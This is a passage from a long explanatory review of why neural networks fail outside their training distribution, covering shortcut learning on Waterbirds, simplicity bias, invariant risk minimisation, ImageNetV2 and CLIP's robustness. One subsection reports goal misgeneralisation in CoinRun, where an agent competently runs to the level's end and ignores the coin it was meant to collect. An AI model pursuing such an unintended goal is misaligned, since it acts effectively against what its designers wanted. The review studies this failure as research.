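| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other customers |

Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to distinguish its inputs from the training inputs. The more easily the classifier could tell them apart, the closer the model's predictions generally were to the constant answer. The evidence from the Amazon reviews is weaker because the researchers kept only test reviews that the model had misclassified. A model is often less certain about its mistakes, which would bring those predictions closer to the constant even without any drift.

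A layer multiplies the representation it receives by its weights and adds constants that do not depend on the input. Under the proposed mechanism, the trained weights respond strongly to only a few directions, and familiar inputs produce representations that lie mostly along them. For example, if a layer responds only to the first coordinate, the representation (3, 0) passes through at full strength, while (0, 3) disappears. Kang and colleagues found that in the later layers of networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, these weighted signals shrank as the inputs became less familiar, which left the added constants to determine most of the output. When they set the representation in a late layer to zero, the network returned almost exactly the best constant answer.

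Kang and colleagues also prove, for deep ReLU networks in an idealised setting, that only representations close to a single direction in each layer can produce a large output. They hypothesise, but do not prove, that the representations of unfamiliar inputs are not close to this direction.

The drift does not occur for every unfamiliar input. Adversarial images, which are altered to cause errors, produced larger signals in an MNIST classifier and pushed its predictions further from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted towards the constant when the images were blurred, but gave higher ages when they contained random black and white specks. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. They have no rule for predicting when the drift will occur.

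Engineers can use this drift towards a constant prediction where it occurs. Suppose a classifier for ten equally common classes earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses 4 for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining to answer. If a network predicts these rewards, its best constant prediction is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 for each class and 0 for declining. A network that drifts towards these values will decline more often, as Kang and colleagues found with the networks they trained. An ordinary classifier drifts towards the class frequencies instead, so it continues to guess.

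Drift towards a constant is consistent with linear continuation, because a constant is a straight line with slope zero. The experiments also changed the inputs in different ways. Xu and colleagues tested inputs ever further from the origin, where even a small slope eventually produces a large output. A blurred photograph or a sketch differs from an ordinary photograph mostly in direction, and a trained network may respond weakly in the new direction. Such an image is not necessarily further from the origin, because pixel values have a fixed range.

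*Exactness at Inference* attributes the difference partly to restrictions on the network, such as probabilities that cannot exceed 1 and normalisation layers that keep internal signals at a standard size. This explanation is incomplete, because a classifier with bounded probabilities can still be almost certain of a wrong class, which is usually far from the best constant answer, and Kang and colleagues found similar shrinking in networks without normalisation.

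### Two general explanations

Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, ask why physical laws extrapolate so much better than networks. They describe a function by the differential equation it satisfies (y″ = −y for the sine) and regard functions with shorter equations as simpler. They argue that networks' building blocks are too similar in this sense, and support this with a proposition that such a model will be far from some function that fits the data.

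The proof covers only models whose building blocks all satisfy one fixed linear equation for every setting of the weights. Tanh and sigmoid units with adjustable weights satisfy no such equation, so it does not apply to ordinary networks. The proof also measures the difference on an interval that contains the data, so the difference may lie within the training range.

Dakhmouche and Gorji also prove that the output of a tanh or sigmoid network with one input approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input goes to infinity. They summarise this as levelling off at the border of the training range, but their proof does not show that it happens there. The sigmoid network that learned x² up to x = 3 levelled off at 20 or more, above the target's value of 9 at the border.

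One proposed remedy is to add together sigmoid networks of different depths. The mean squared error outside the training range fell from 1.172 to 0.082 for a sine and from 0.218 to 0.149 for a quadratic, but rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076 for a tanh. On electricity data, the error fell by 23% over the shortest forecasting window and by 1% over the longest. The combined network still consists of sigmoid units, so it must also level off eventually, and any advantage on a sine can last only a limited distance beyond the training range.

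*Exactness at Inference* proposes the stricter criterion that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. A ReLU network can represent |x| exactly, and after training on an interval that includes the corner at zero, it extrapolates almost without error. The data must also reveal the whole structure. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but one trained on only three of them will not produce the other 47.

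This criterion correctly separates |x| from x², whereas an explanation based only on too little data or too small a network would not. As a condition for exact answers everywhere, it is close to a definition, because a function that is always right must agree with the true one. But many tasks don't require exact answers. A classifier only has to put an input on the correct side of a boundary, and a prediction with a 1% error may be good enough. The paper mentions that a network that levels off can stay close to a target that also levels off, without having learned anything about that region. It also holds that high accuracy on unfamiliar inputs would not refute the criterion, and requires exact agreement on inputs chosen by an adversary. The criterion is therefore of little help in predicting how often approximate networks will be useful.

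### How much the designers did

The graph networks support Sutton's view that the credit for such successes belongs to the researchers. People knew that shortest paths require a minimum and that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, and they built this knowledge into the networks. Xu and colleagues themselves say that finding the right nonlinear step often requires expert knowledge or an extensive search over models.

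*Exactness at Inference* gives an even clearer example. The target depended only on the distance from a centre, and some networks received only that distance as input, so changing the angle could not affect their output. Their error was 0.049 at familiar angles and 0.046 at new ones. At new distances, where they had to rely on what they had learned, their error was 4.88, twice that of ordinary networks.

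But a built-in minimum does not find shortest paths by itself, because the small network g still had to learn to add a distance and an edge length. A ReLU network can also represent functions that add correctly for edge lengths up to 5 and then bend away. Those functions would fit the training graphs equally well, but training did not produce them. This is partly due to the ReLU units and the random starting weights, which make bends far from the training data rare. On a strong version of Sutton's reply, these are also the designers' work, but nobody chose them with shortest paths in mind.

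The alternatives to gradient descent also depend on their designers' choices. *Exactness at Inference* recommends searching for an explicit formula, and its search recovered sin(x² + y²) exactly from the training points. Without sine in the list of permitted operations, the search returned a wrong formula, though its much larger error on the training points could have served as a warning.

Xu and colleagues suggest that useful nonlinear features could also come from pretraining on large amounts of unlabelled data, including data from outside the range of the labelled examples. The designer would then not need to know the right formula, but a sceptic could object that the pretraining data had already covered the range of the test data.

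## When two rules fit the training data and the network learns the wrong one

Networks also fail on inputs well inside the range of their data. Two rules may sort a set of photographs of birds almost equally well, for example one based on the bird and one based on the scenery behind it. Researchers call a rule a shortcut if it works on the training distribution because of a correlation that fails elsewhere. Shortcuts are a good test of Sutton's complaint because an experimenter can make sure a correct rule is available and then see whether gradient descent finds it.

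### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of forests, lakes or the sea. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds have a matching background, which leaves four groups of very unequal size:

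| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

A rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of the Waterbirds training images. Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on these images until it fitted every one. Its accuracy on new images, with groups weighted by their proportions in the training set, was 97.3%. Its worst-group accuracy, or accuracy on the group it handled worst, was 60.0%. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) also reports that the worst group under ordinary training is waterbirds on land.

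This problem is hard to detect with an ordinary held-out test, because getting every waterbird on land wrong would lower average accuracy by only 1.2 points. All four groups occur in training, so a test with different proportions is only a density shift. But in a test made up entirely of waterbirds on land, they are 86 times as common as in training, and that factor is too large for the guarantee on density shifts to help.

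The network was right about all 56 waterbirds on land in its training set but wrong about 40% of new ones, so it had probably memorised many of the 56. Sagawa and colleagues tried to reduce these errors with group DRO, which minimises the average loss of the worst group instead of the overall average. But once a network fits every training example, by memorising if necessary, no group has any loss left to reduce. Worst-group accuracy rose to 76.9% on Waterbirds but stayed at 41.1% on a dataset of celebrity faces. When they made the penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger than usual, the network could no longer memorise everything, and group DRO reached 84.6% on Waterbirds. Plain training, which minimises the average loss, fell to 21.3% under the same penalty because it fitted the larger groups instead of the rare one. Group DRO also needs a group label for every training image, so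 someone has to know about the shortcut beforehand.

### The simplest feature wins

One explanation is that backgrounds are easier to learn than birds. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured how strong a preference for simple functions can be. Their artificial examples had 50 coordinates, each of which determined the label on its own. A single cut on the first coordinate separated the two classes. On each of the other coordinates, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cuts.

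After training, they shuffled the values of some coordinates among the examples, which broke the link between those coordinates and the label. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones left it unchanged. The result was the same with 249 complex coordinates and one simple one. Networks trained without the simple coordinate reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the complex ones.

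The same happened with images that showed a handwritten zero above a car or a one above a truck. Standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit, although a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy. In another experiment, the simple coordinate gave the right label only 95% of the time, while the other coordinates would have given 100% accuracy. The networks still used only the simple coordinate and stayed at about 95%, so the bias towards simplicity lowered accuracy even on the training distribution.

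Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. One coordinate is 1 for the first class and −1 for the second. Another is 0 for one class and equally often 1 or −1 for the other, and the rest are noise. A rough calculation shows why the network ignores the second coordinate:

1. The first step changes a weight roughly in proportion to the average of the label times the input.
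2. For the simple coordinate this product is always 1, so its weights grow at once. For the other coordinate the positive and negative values cancel, so its weights hardly move.
3. The theorem uses the hinge loss, which is exactly zero once the output times the label reaches 1. The simple coordinate soon achieves this for nearly every example, and after that nothing pushes the other weights away from their random starting values.

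Shah and colleagues only conjecture that such extreme behaviour is common in real data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that the evidence came from partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature.

### When both rules are equally simple

Networks also use shortcuts that are no simpler than the correct rule. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) start from a case in which this should not happen. Each example has a shape value of 1 or −1, which always equals the label, and a background value of 1 or −1, which usually does. The maximum-margin classifier ignores the background, however strong the correlation. They then looked at how real data differ from this case and found two differences that cause classifiers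 to use the shortcut.

The geometric cause comes from differences in how hard examples are to classify. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights that make the output times the label at least 1 on every training example. Nagarajan and colleagues observed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that fitting more examples takes larger weights, and they suspect that larger samples contain more hard cases. The argument then goes as follows:

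1. Classifying every example by shape takes large weights, because the many examples with matching backgrounds include hard ones.
2. Classifying only the few mismatched examples by shape takes much smaller weights.
3. A classifier can therefore use the background for the matching examples and shape for the mismatched ones, with smaller weights in total.
4. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights, so it uses the background.

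Suppose the hardest matching bird has a shape value of 0.2 and a background value of 1, while the mismatched birds have a shape value of 1 and a background value of −1. Shape alone needs a weight of 5 to give the hardest matching bird an output of 1, since 5 × 0.2 = 1. Weights of 5/3 for shape and 2/3 for background also give exactly 1 on both kinds of bird, and the length of this weight vector is only 1.8. A hard bird on a mismatched background then gets an output of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, which is wrong, although shape alone would classify it correctly.

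If r is the size of the shape weights needed for the mismatched examples, divided by the size needed for all of them, the theorem says that

1 − 2√r ≤ background weight ≤ 1/r − 1

As mismatched examples become rarer, r approaches zero and the background weight must be at least about 1. When fitting the mismatched examples is as hard as fitting all the examples, r is 1 and the background weight cannot be above zero.

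The statistical cause is that gradient descent is stopped after a finite time, and it operates even when the maximum-margin classifier would ignore the background. Let p be the share of examples with a matching background. At the start every example has the same loss, so the first step moves the background weight 2p − 1 times as far as the shape weight, or 0.9 times as far when p = 0.95. Under the exponential loss, e^(−u), the background weight then levels off at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), or about 1.5, where the gradients from the matching and mismatched examples cancel. The shape weight keeps growing, but only at the logarithmic pace that Soudry and colleagues found. At a learning rate of 1, it would take more than five million steps to reach ten times the background weight. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the background's influence fades at this logarithmic rate in a wider class of linear tasks,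 and that it fades more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

This classifier is right on all four combinations of shape and background, but it can go wrong when a shape is fainter or a background is stronger than in training. To isolate the effect in real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a training set with two versions of each image, one with a matching marker and one with a mismatched marker, then duplicated the matching versions until there were ten for every mismatched one. Duplicates do not change the maximum-margin solution, so they cannot add to the geometric cause. Networks trained on the duplicated set relied more on the marker than networks trained without the duplicates, for both digits and CIFAR-10.

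### A perfect feature that loses to a shortcut

Gradient descent may learn a shortcut even when a linear rule would classify every example correctly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* with an artificial task in which each example consists of 300 numbers. The first number, the shortcut, is 10 or −10 and has the same sign as the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. The second is the label itself, 1 or −1, and the other 298 are random noise. A linear classifier with a weight of 1 on the second number and 0 on the rest would always be right. After 50,000 passes through 1,000 training examples, the linear classifier they trained had a training accuracy of 100% but a test accuracy below 40%.

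The explanation again relies on the preference for small weights:

1. The shortcut is ten times as large as the label, so a weight of 0.1 on it has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the label.
2. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on the exceptions, the training examples that break the correlation.
3. Noise can correct these. Every example has its own pattern of noise, and adding a small multiple of that pattern to the weights raises the output on that example strongly while changing the other outputs slightly and at random.
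4. If there are few exceptions, the shortcut and the noise together take smaller weights than the correct rule.

Suppose only one of the 1,000 examples is an exception. A shortcut weight of 0.17 and noise weights with a total length of 0.17 will usually classify all of them with the required margin. The combined length is 0.24, compared with 1 for the correct rule. Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the correct feature if the exceptions are rare enough, the noise has enough dimensions and the shortcut is large enough. On new exceptions it then does no better than chance, because their noise was not in the training data. This classifier had fewer weights than examples, although researchers often blame shortcuts on networks having more.

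Puli and colleagues changed the loss. A classifier that uses only the correct feature has the same margin on every example, whereas one that uses a shortcut has larger margins where the shortcut holds than where it fails. To favour equal margins, their losses rise again once an example's margin exceeds a threshold. On Waterbirds, four such losses raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, though these are averages of only two runs. Because the training algorithm stayed the same, the preference for the shortcut in this case came from combining gradient descent with a particular loss.

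However, a preference for large margins cannot explain every shortcut. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained relied on one simple coordinate, even though using all the coordinates would have given a much larger margin.

### The right feature, learned but underused

A network that relies on the background may never have learned to recognise birds, or it may recognise them but give that information too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by showing trained networks the same birds on plain grey backgrounds. When 95% of the training images had matching backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on grey ones. When every training image had a matching background, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained on balanced data reached 94.7%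 on the grey images, so the matching backgrounds had hardly affected how well the networks could recognise birds.

Kirichenko and colleagues then kept all the layers of a trained network except the last. They trained a new last layer on a small set in which every group was equally common, which amounts to fitting a linear classifier to the features the network had already learned. Worst-group accuracy rose on all four datasets:

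| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Plain training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Kind of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Words such as "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Much of the failure therefore came from how the last layer weighted the features. This narrows the sceptical claim considerably, since gradient descent had found a feature that works on unusual backgrounds even though fitting the training data didn't require it. But getting the network to rely on that feature instead of the background took extra data, which people had to collect and label with the shortcut in mind.

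Retraining the last layer lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%, so the original network was better by the standard it was trained on. The bird determines the label, but the network does not recognise every bird, so the background is useful evidence as long as it usually matches the bird.

The method has limits. The Waterbirds networks had first been trained on ImageNet, which may be where they learned to recognise birds. Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without pretraining on other images, except for the digits above vehicles when the digit always matched the label. In that case, the vehicle was hard to recover from the network's features, as Shah and colleagues' results would suggest. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found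 that it could improve performance on the worst group but left the model susceptible to shortcuts.

The rare groups may also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species within a rare group of Waterbirds, and most existing methods lost accuracy on their worst group. One method that had slightly outperformed the paper's own on the original data dropped by about 34.7%. On coloured digits, last-layer retraining also lost much of its benefit when the rare group changed. The paper's method held up better, but it too protects only against the kinds of change its designers allowed for.

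### Looking for what stays the same

If nobody knows what the shortcut is, differences between datasets may reveal it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed training on several datasets, or environments, that contain the same concept but different biases. The method, IRM, splits the network into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w on top. It minimises the total loss while requiring that the same w be the best possible classifier on Φ's features in every environment.

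Seminar slides by the research group BayesGroup describe a test with coloured digits that illustrates the idea. The label indicates whether a digit is below 5, but the experimenters flip it at random in 25% of cases, so shape predicts it 75% of the time. As in the earlier example, colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test, so using colour fits the training data better than using shape. But a classifier that uses only colour should be 90% confident in the first environment and 80% in the second, so no single colour-based classifier is best in both. A classifier that uses only shape should be 75% confident in each, so it meets the condition.

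This works only if the environments differ in how often colour matches the label. If colour matched the label 90% of the time in both, it would meet the condition just as shape does. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the main theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues therefore assumes sufficiently diverse environments, as well as linear models.

The condition is also too hard to compute directly, so people use an approximation. Several groups, including Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found IRM unreliable at learning invariant features. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the approximation can miss the invariant rule even in very simple problems like those that motivated the method, and can then do worse than plain training. Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant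 Risk Minimization*, report that IRM's performance can drop sharply when the shortcut is strongly correlated with the label, which is when IRM is most needed.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four authors, later published the best-known comparison of such methods, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They built DomainBed, a collection of datasets in which a network trains on several domains and is tested on another. They reran every method from scratch under equal conditions, and none beat plain training by a significant margin. They claim only that improvement proved hard to get on these datasets, not that it is impossible. *ERM++* (2023) reported that plain training with better tuning outperformed all the recent methods on DomainBed. Nagarajan and colleagues think the 2020 comparison does not vindicate plain training, because researchers may simply not have found a substantial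 improvement yet.

### An agent that runs past the coin

Rewards can be as ambiguous as labels. CoinRun is a simple platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" therefore earned the same reward in every level, and more training on such levels could not distinguish them. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent could miss it and run on to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin in the middle of the level, and the agent typically ignored it.

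On new levels, the CoinRun agent avoids the obstacles and reliably reaches a place that its designers did not care about. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where the "goal" is whatever outcome the behaviour keeps bringing about. It differs from a failure of competence, in which an agent scores poorly because it falls into lava or gets stuck. The agent's skills carried over because the obstacles varied from level to level in training and it had to deal with them to earn any reward, whereas the coin's position never varied.

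The score alone does not show whether an agent failed because it was incompetent or because it pursued the wrong goal. To find out, an experimenter has to separate the possible goals, here by moving the coin, and watch which one the agent pursues. A competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm because it can keep acting effectively towards that goal, whereas an incompetent agent usually achieves little.

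More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent missed the coin less often when more of the training levels had it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere, including in the 80% where it had never seen one.

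## Image classifiers on new photographs, and the effect of broader training data

Varied training levels helped the CoinRun agent, and broader training data also make image classifiers more reliable on unfamiliar pictures. One possible explanation, from the sceptics' fourth premise, is that the broader data already covered the kinds of pictures in the test. Researchers can check this because some very large image training sets are public, so they can remove part of one and retrain the network.

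### A second test set for ImageNet

For nearly a decade, researchers compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images, so they may have unintentionally tuned their models to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the procedure used for the original. They collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. At least ten online workers judged whether each image showed a given object, and the share who selected the image is its selection frequency. For each of the 1,000 classes, the researchers chose ten images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test images.

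Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test images than on the old ones. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point of accuracy gained on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. If tuning to the old test images had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most.

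Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. When they chose the images with the highest selection frequencies from the same pool, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set instead of 11.8 points lower. Both selections contained correctly labelled Flickr photographs of the same classes. A density shift towards harder images was therefore enough to change accuracy by about 14 points.

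In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced a flaw in the matching to the small number of workers per image. A selection frequency based on ten people is a noisy estimate. The Flickr pool contained more hard images than ImageNet, so a Flickr image that appeared to match an ImageNet image was more likely to have scored high by chance. With 40 workers per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. ImageNetV2 is thus weaker evidence of fragile classifiers than the original drop suggested.

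### Accuracy on the line

The stable ranking is part of a wider pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared the accuracy of more than 3,000 models on held-out examples from the training distribution with their accuracy on a new distribution. For many shifts, the relationship between the two accuracies is nearly linear, and accuracy is usually much lower on the new distribution.

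The line is straightest on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. On this scale, AlexNet's score fell by 0.31 on ImageNetV2 and the best model's fell by 0.36. The score of an older method without a neural network fell by 0.32, as its accuracy dropped from 35.1% to 24.1%.

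Recht and colleagues had offered a simple model of why this happens. Suppose a classifier with skill s is right about an image of difficulty τ with probability Φ(s − τ), and difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its accuracy on the whole test set is then

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

The probit of the accuracy is therefore a linear function of skill on any such test set, so the probits on two test sets are linearly related, and a more skilled classifier does better on both. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration and not as the true explanation.

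The following table gives some of Miller and colleagues' results. R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for.

| Training data | New test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A replication of its test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes, with photographs from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
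| Wildlife cameras, after pretraining on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, without pretraining | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a network's size, training time, optimiser or number of training images only moved it along the line. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests, which do not use gradient descent, lay on the same line, so the loss of accuracy under these shifts is not unique to gradient descent.

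Miller and colleagues also prove that a line arises in an idealised case. The inputs of two classes scatter around the points μ and −μ in d dimensions, with standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift changes the standard deviation to γσ and moves the centre of the first class to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1 (the other class moves to the opposite point). A linear classifier with weights θ of length 1 has accuracy Φ(θ · μ/σ) before the shift. Putting the new values into the same formula gives

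Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) θ · Δ

In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so θ · Δ is about 1/√d and the last term is close to zero. All classifiers trained without information about Δ therefore lie near one line. Pretraining on other data can move a classifier above that line if the data contain information about Δ.

### Where the line breaks down

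Miller and colleagues found no precise linear relationship between classifiers' accuracy on tissue slides from hospitals in the training data and their accuracy on slides from a new hospital. Classifiers with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. The linear fit was also poor (R² = 0.44) when they added independent random noise to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images. It improved to R² = 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images, which is consistent with a version of their theory.

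Accuracy on the new distribution can even fall as accuracy on the old one rises. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data together with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the correct answer, can be enough to cause this. A classifier that fits wrong labels may have to put weight on such features, and it then makes errors when they change. Shortcuts can have the same effect, as on Waterbirds, where the network with the higher average accuracy did worse on the rare group.

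A good held-out score therefore predicts success on a new distribution only for certain kinds of shift, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way of telling in advance which kind they face.

### Height above the line

If a model does better on new images, it may simply be a better classifier all round. To separate this from robustness, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness as height above the line:

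ρ(f) = new accuracy of f − β(old accuracy of f)

Here β(a) is the accuracy on the new test that the line predicts for an ordinary model with accuracy a on the original test. For a model with 80% accuracy on the original ImageNet test, the straight-line fit of Recht and colleagues predicts about 68.6% on ImageNetV2. If the model reaches 72%, its effective robustness is 3.4 points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used a technique meant to make them robust, such as training on deliberately distorted images. Most of these techniques gave no effective robustness on unmodified photographs from new sources. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped across several shifts, and the gains among the most accurate models were typically one or two percentage points. Some models trained on 100 times more data than ImageNet contains gained nothing.

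A much larger gain came with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions from the internet. One network turns an image into a list of numbers and another does the same for a caption. A contrastive loss makes the two lists similar for a matching pair and dissimilar otherwise. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a banana" and picking the closest. This method, called zero-shot classification, needs no labelled examples from the test's own training set.

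Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, tested CLIP on seven image collections from new sources, including sketches, art and video frames. An ordinary ImageNet classifier, ResNet-101, made five times as many mistakes on these as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on the new collections by up to 75%.

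One possible reason is that CLIP had not trained specifically on ImageNet and so could not learn shortcuts that work only there. When Radford and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features on the ImageNet training set, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the new collections fell slightly. The extra points seem to have come from patterns specific to ImageNet, although Radford and colleagues say they cannot confidently explain the result.

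### Language, size or breadth

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of these differences.

To test the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one model on the images with this text, as CLIP is trained, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. On most shifts both followed the same line, far below CLIP. Starting with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness. However, the best captioned model trained from scratch on the original text reached only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches, so a difference in robustness would be hard to detect.

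In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues removed most of the language from a broader data set. They first trained a network on about 15 million Flickr photographs without their captions, then trained it to classify the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on the same photographs with full captions. Both models were more robust than ImageNet-trained models of similar accuracy, so the captions were not the main cause of this robustness. They helped indirectly by letting researchers use varied images without paying people to label them.

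Size alone does not explain the gain either. Earlier experiments had shown that training on a random part of a data set lowers a model's accuracy but leaves it on the same line. Fang and colleagues also found that neither contrastive losses on ImageNet nor the wording of the texts that CLIP compares with an image produced effective robustness. They conclude that the more diverse training distribution is the main cause. Their experiments show that the choice of images matters, but not whether diversity helps a network learn better rules or merely adds training images that resemble the test images.

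### Removing similar images, then a whole style

Near-duplicates of test images explain little of CLIP's accuracy. Radford and colleagues searched its training data for them across 35 test sets and found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. But training images can help without being near-duplicates, as when a sketch of a dog helps a network recognise a different sketch of a dog.

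Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed such images too. They removed duplicates from LAION, a public collection of captioned images from the web, which left about 200 million images, and added the ImageNet training set. They measured similarity with the features of an existing CLIP model. For every test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and removed all LAION images that were more similar to the sketch than that, so the remaining data were no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

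This removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total. When the researchers retrained CLIP on the rest, its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to reach roughly 14%, so CLIP kept about 85% of its advantage without the most similar images.

Many other drawings remained, however. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least 6.4% of the images in a similarly pruned training set were renditions, the group's term for sketches, paintings and graphics with simplified textures. This time the group removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to separate renditions from natural images, and kept only images that the classifiers could identify with high confidence. This produced one training set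 of 57 million natural images and another of 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two styles.

| Training set of 57 million images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained only on natural images, with renditions filtered out, was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on a random sample. The filter had also discarded many ambiguous images, such as collages, which could also have contributed to the drop. But putting renditions back restored the accuracy in full, so their absence is enough to explain it. The ratio of the two models' accuracies stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result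 to hold for larger sets, though they did not train on any.

The model trained only on natural images was as robust as one trained on all of LAION when tested on natural images from new sources, including objects in unusual positions. Removing drawings eliminated most of CLIP's advantage on drawings but none of its advantage on photographs. The result on photographs doesn't prove that CLIP extrapolates to unusual photographs, because LAION probably contains many of those as well.

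### How often a concept appears

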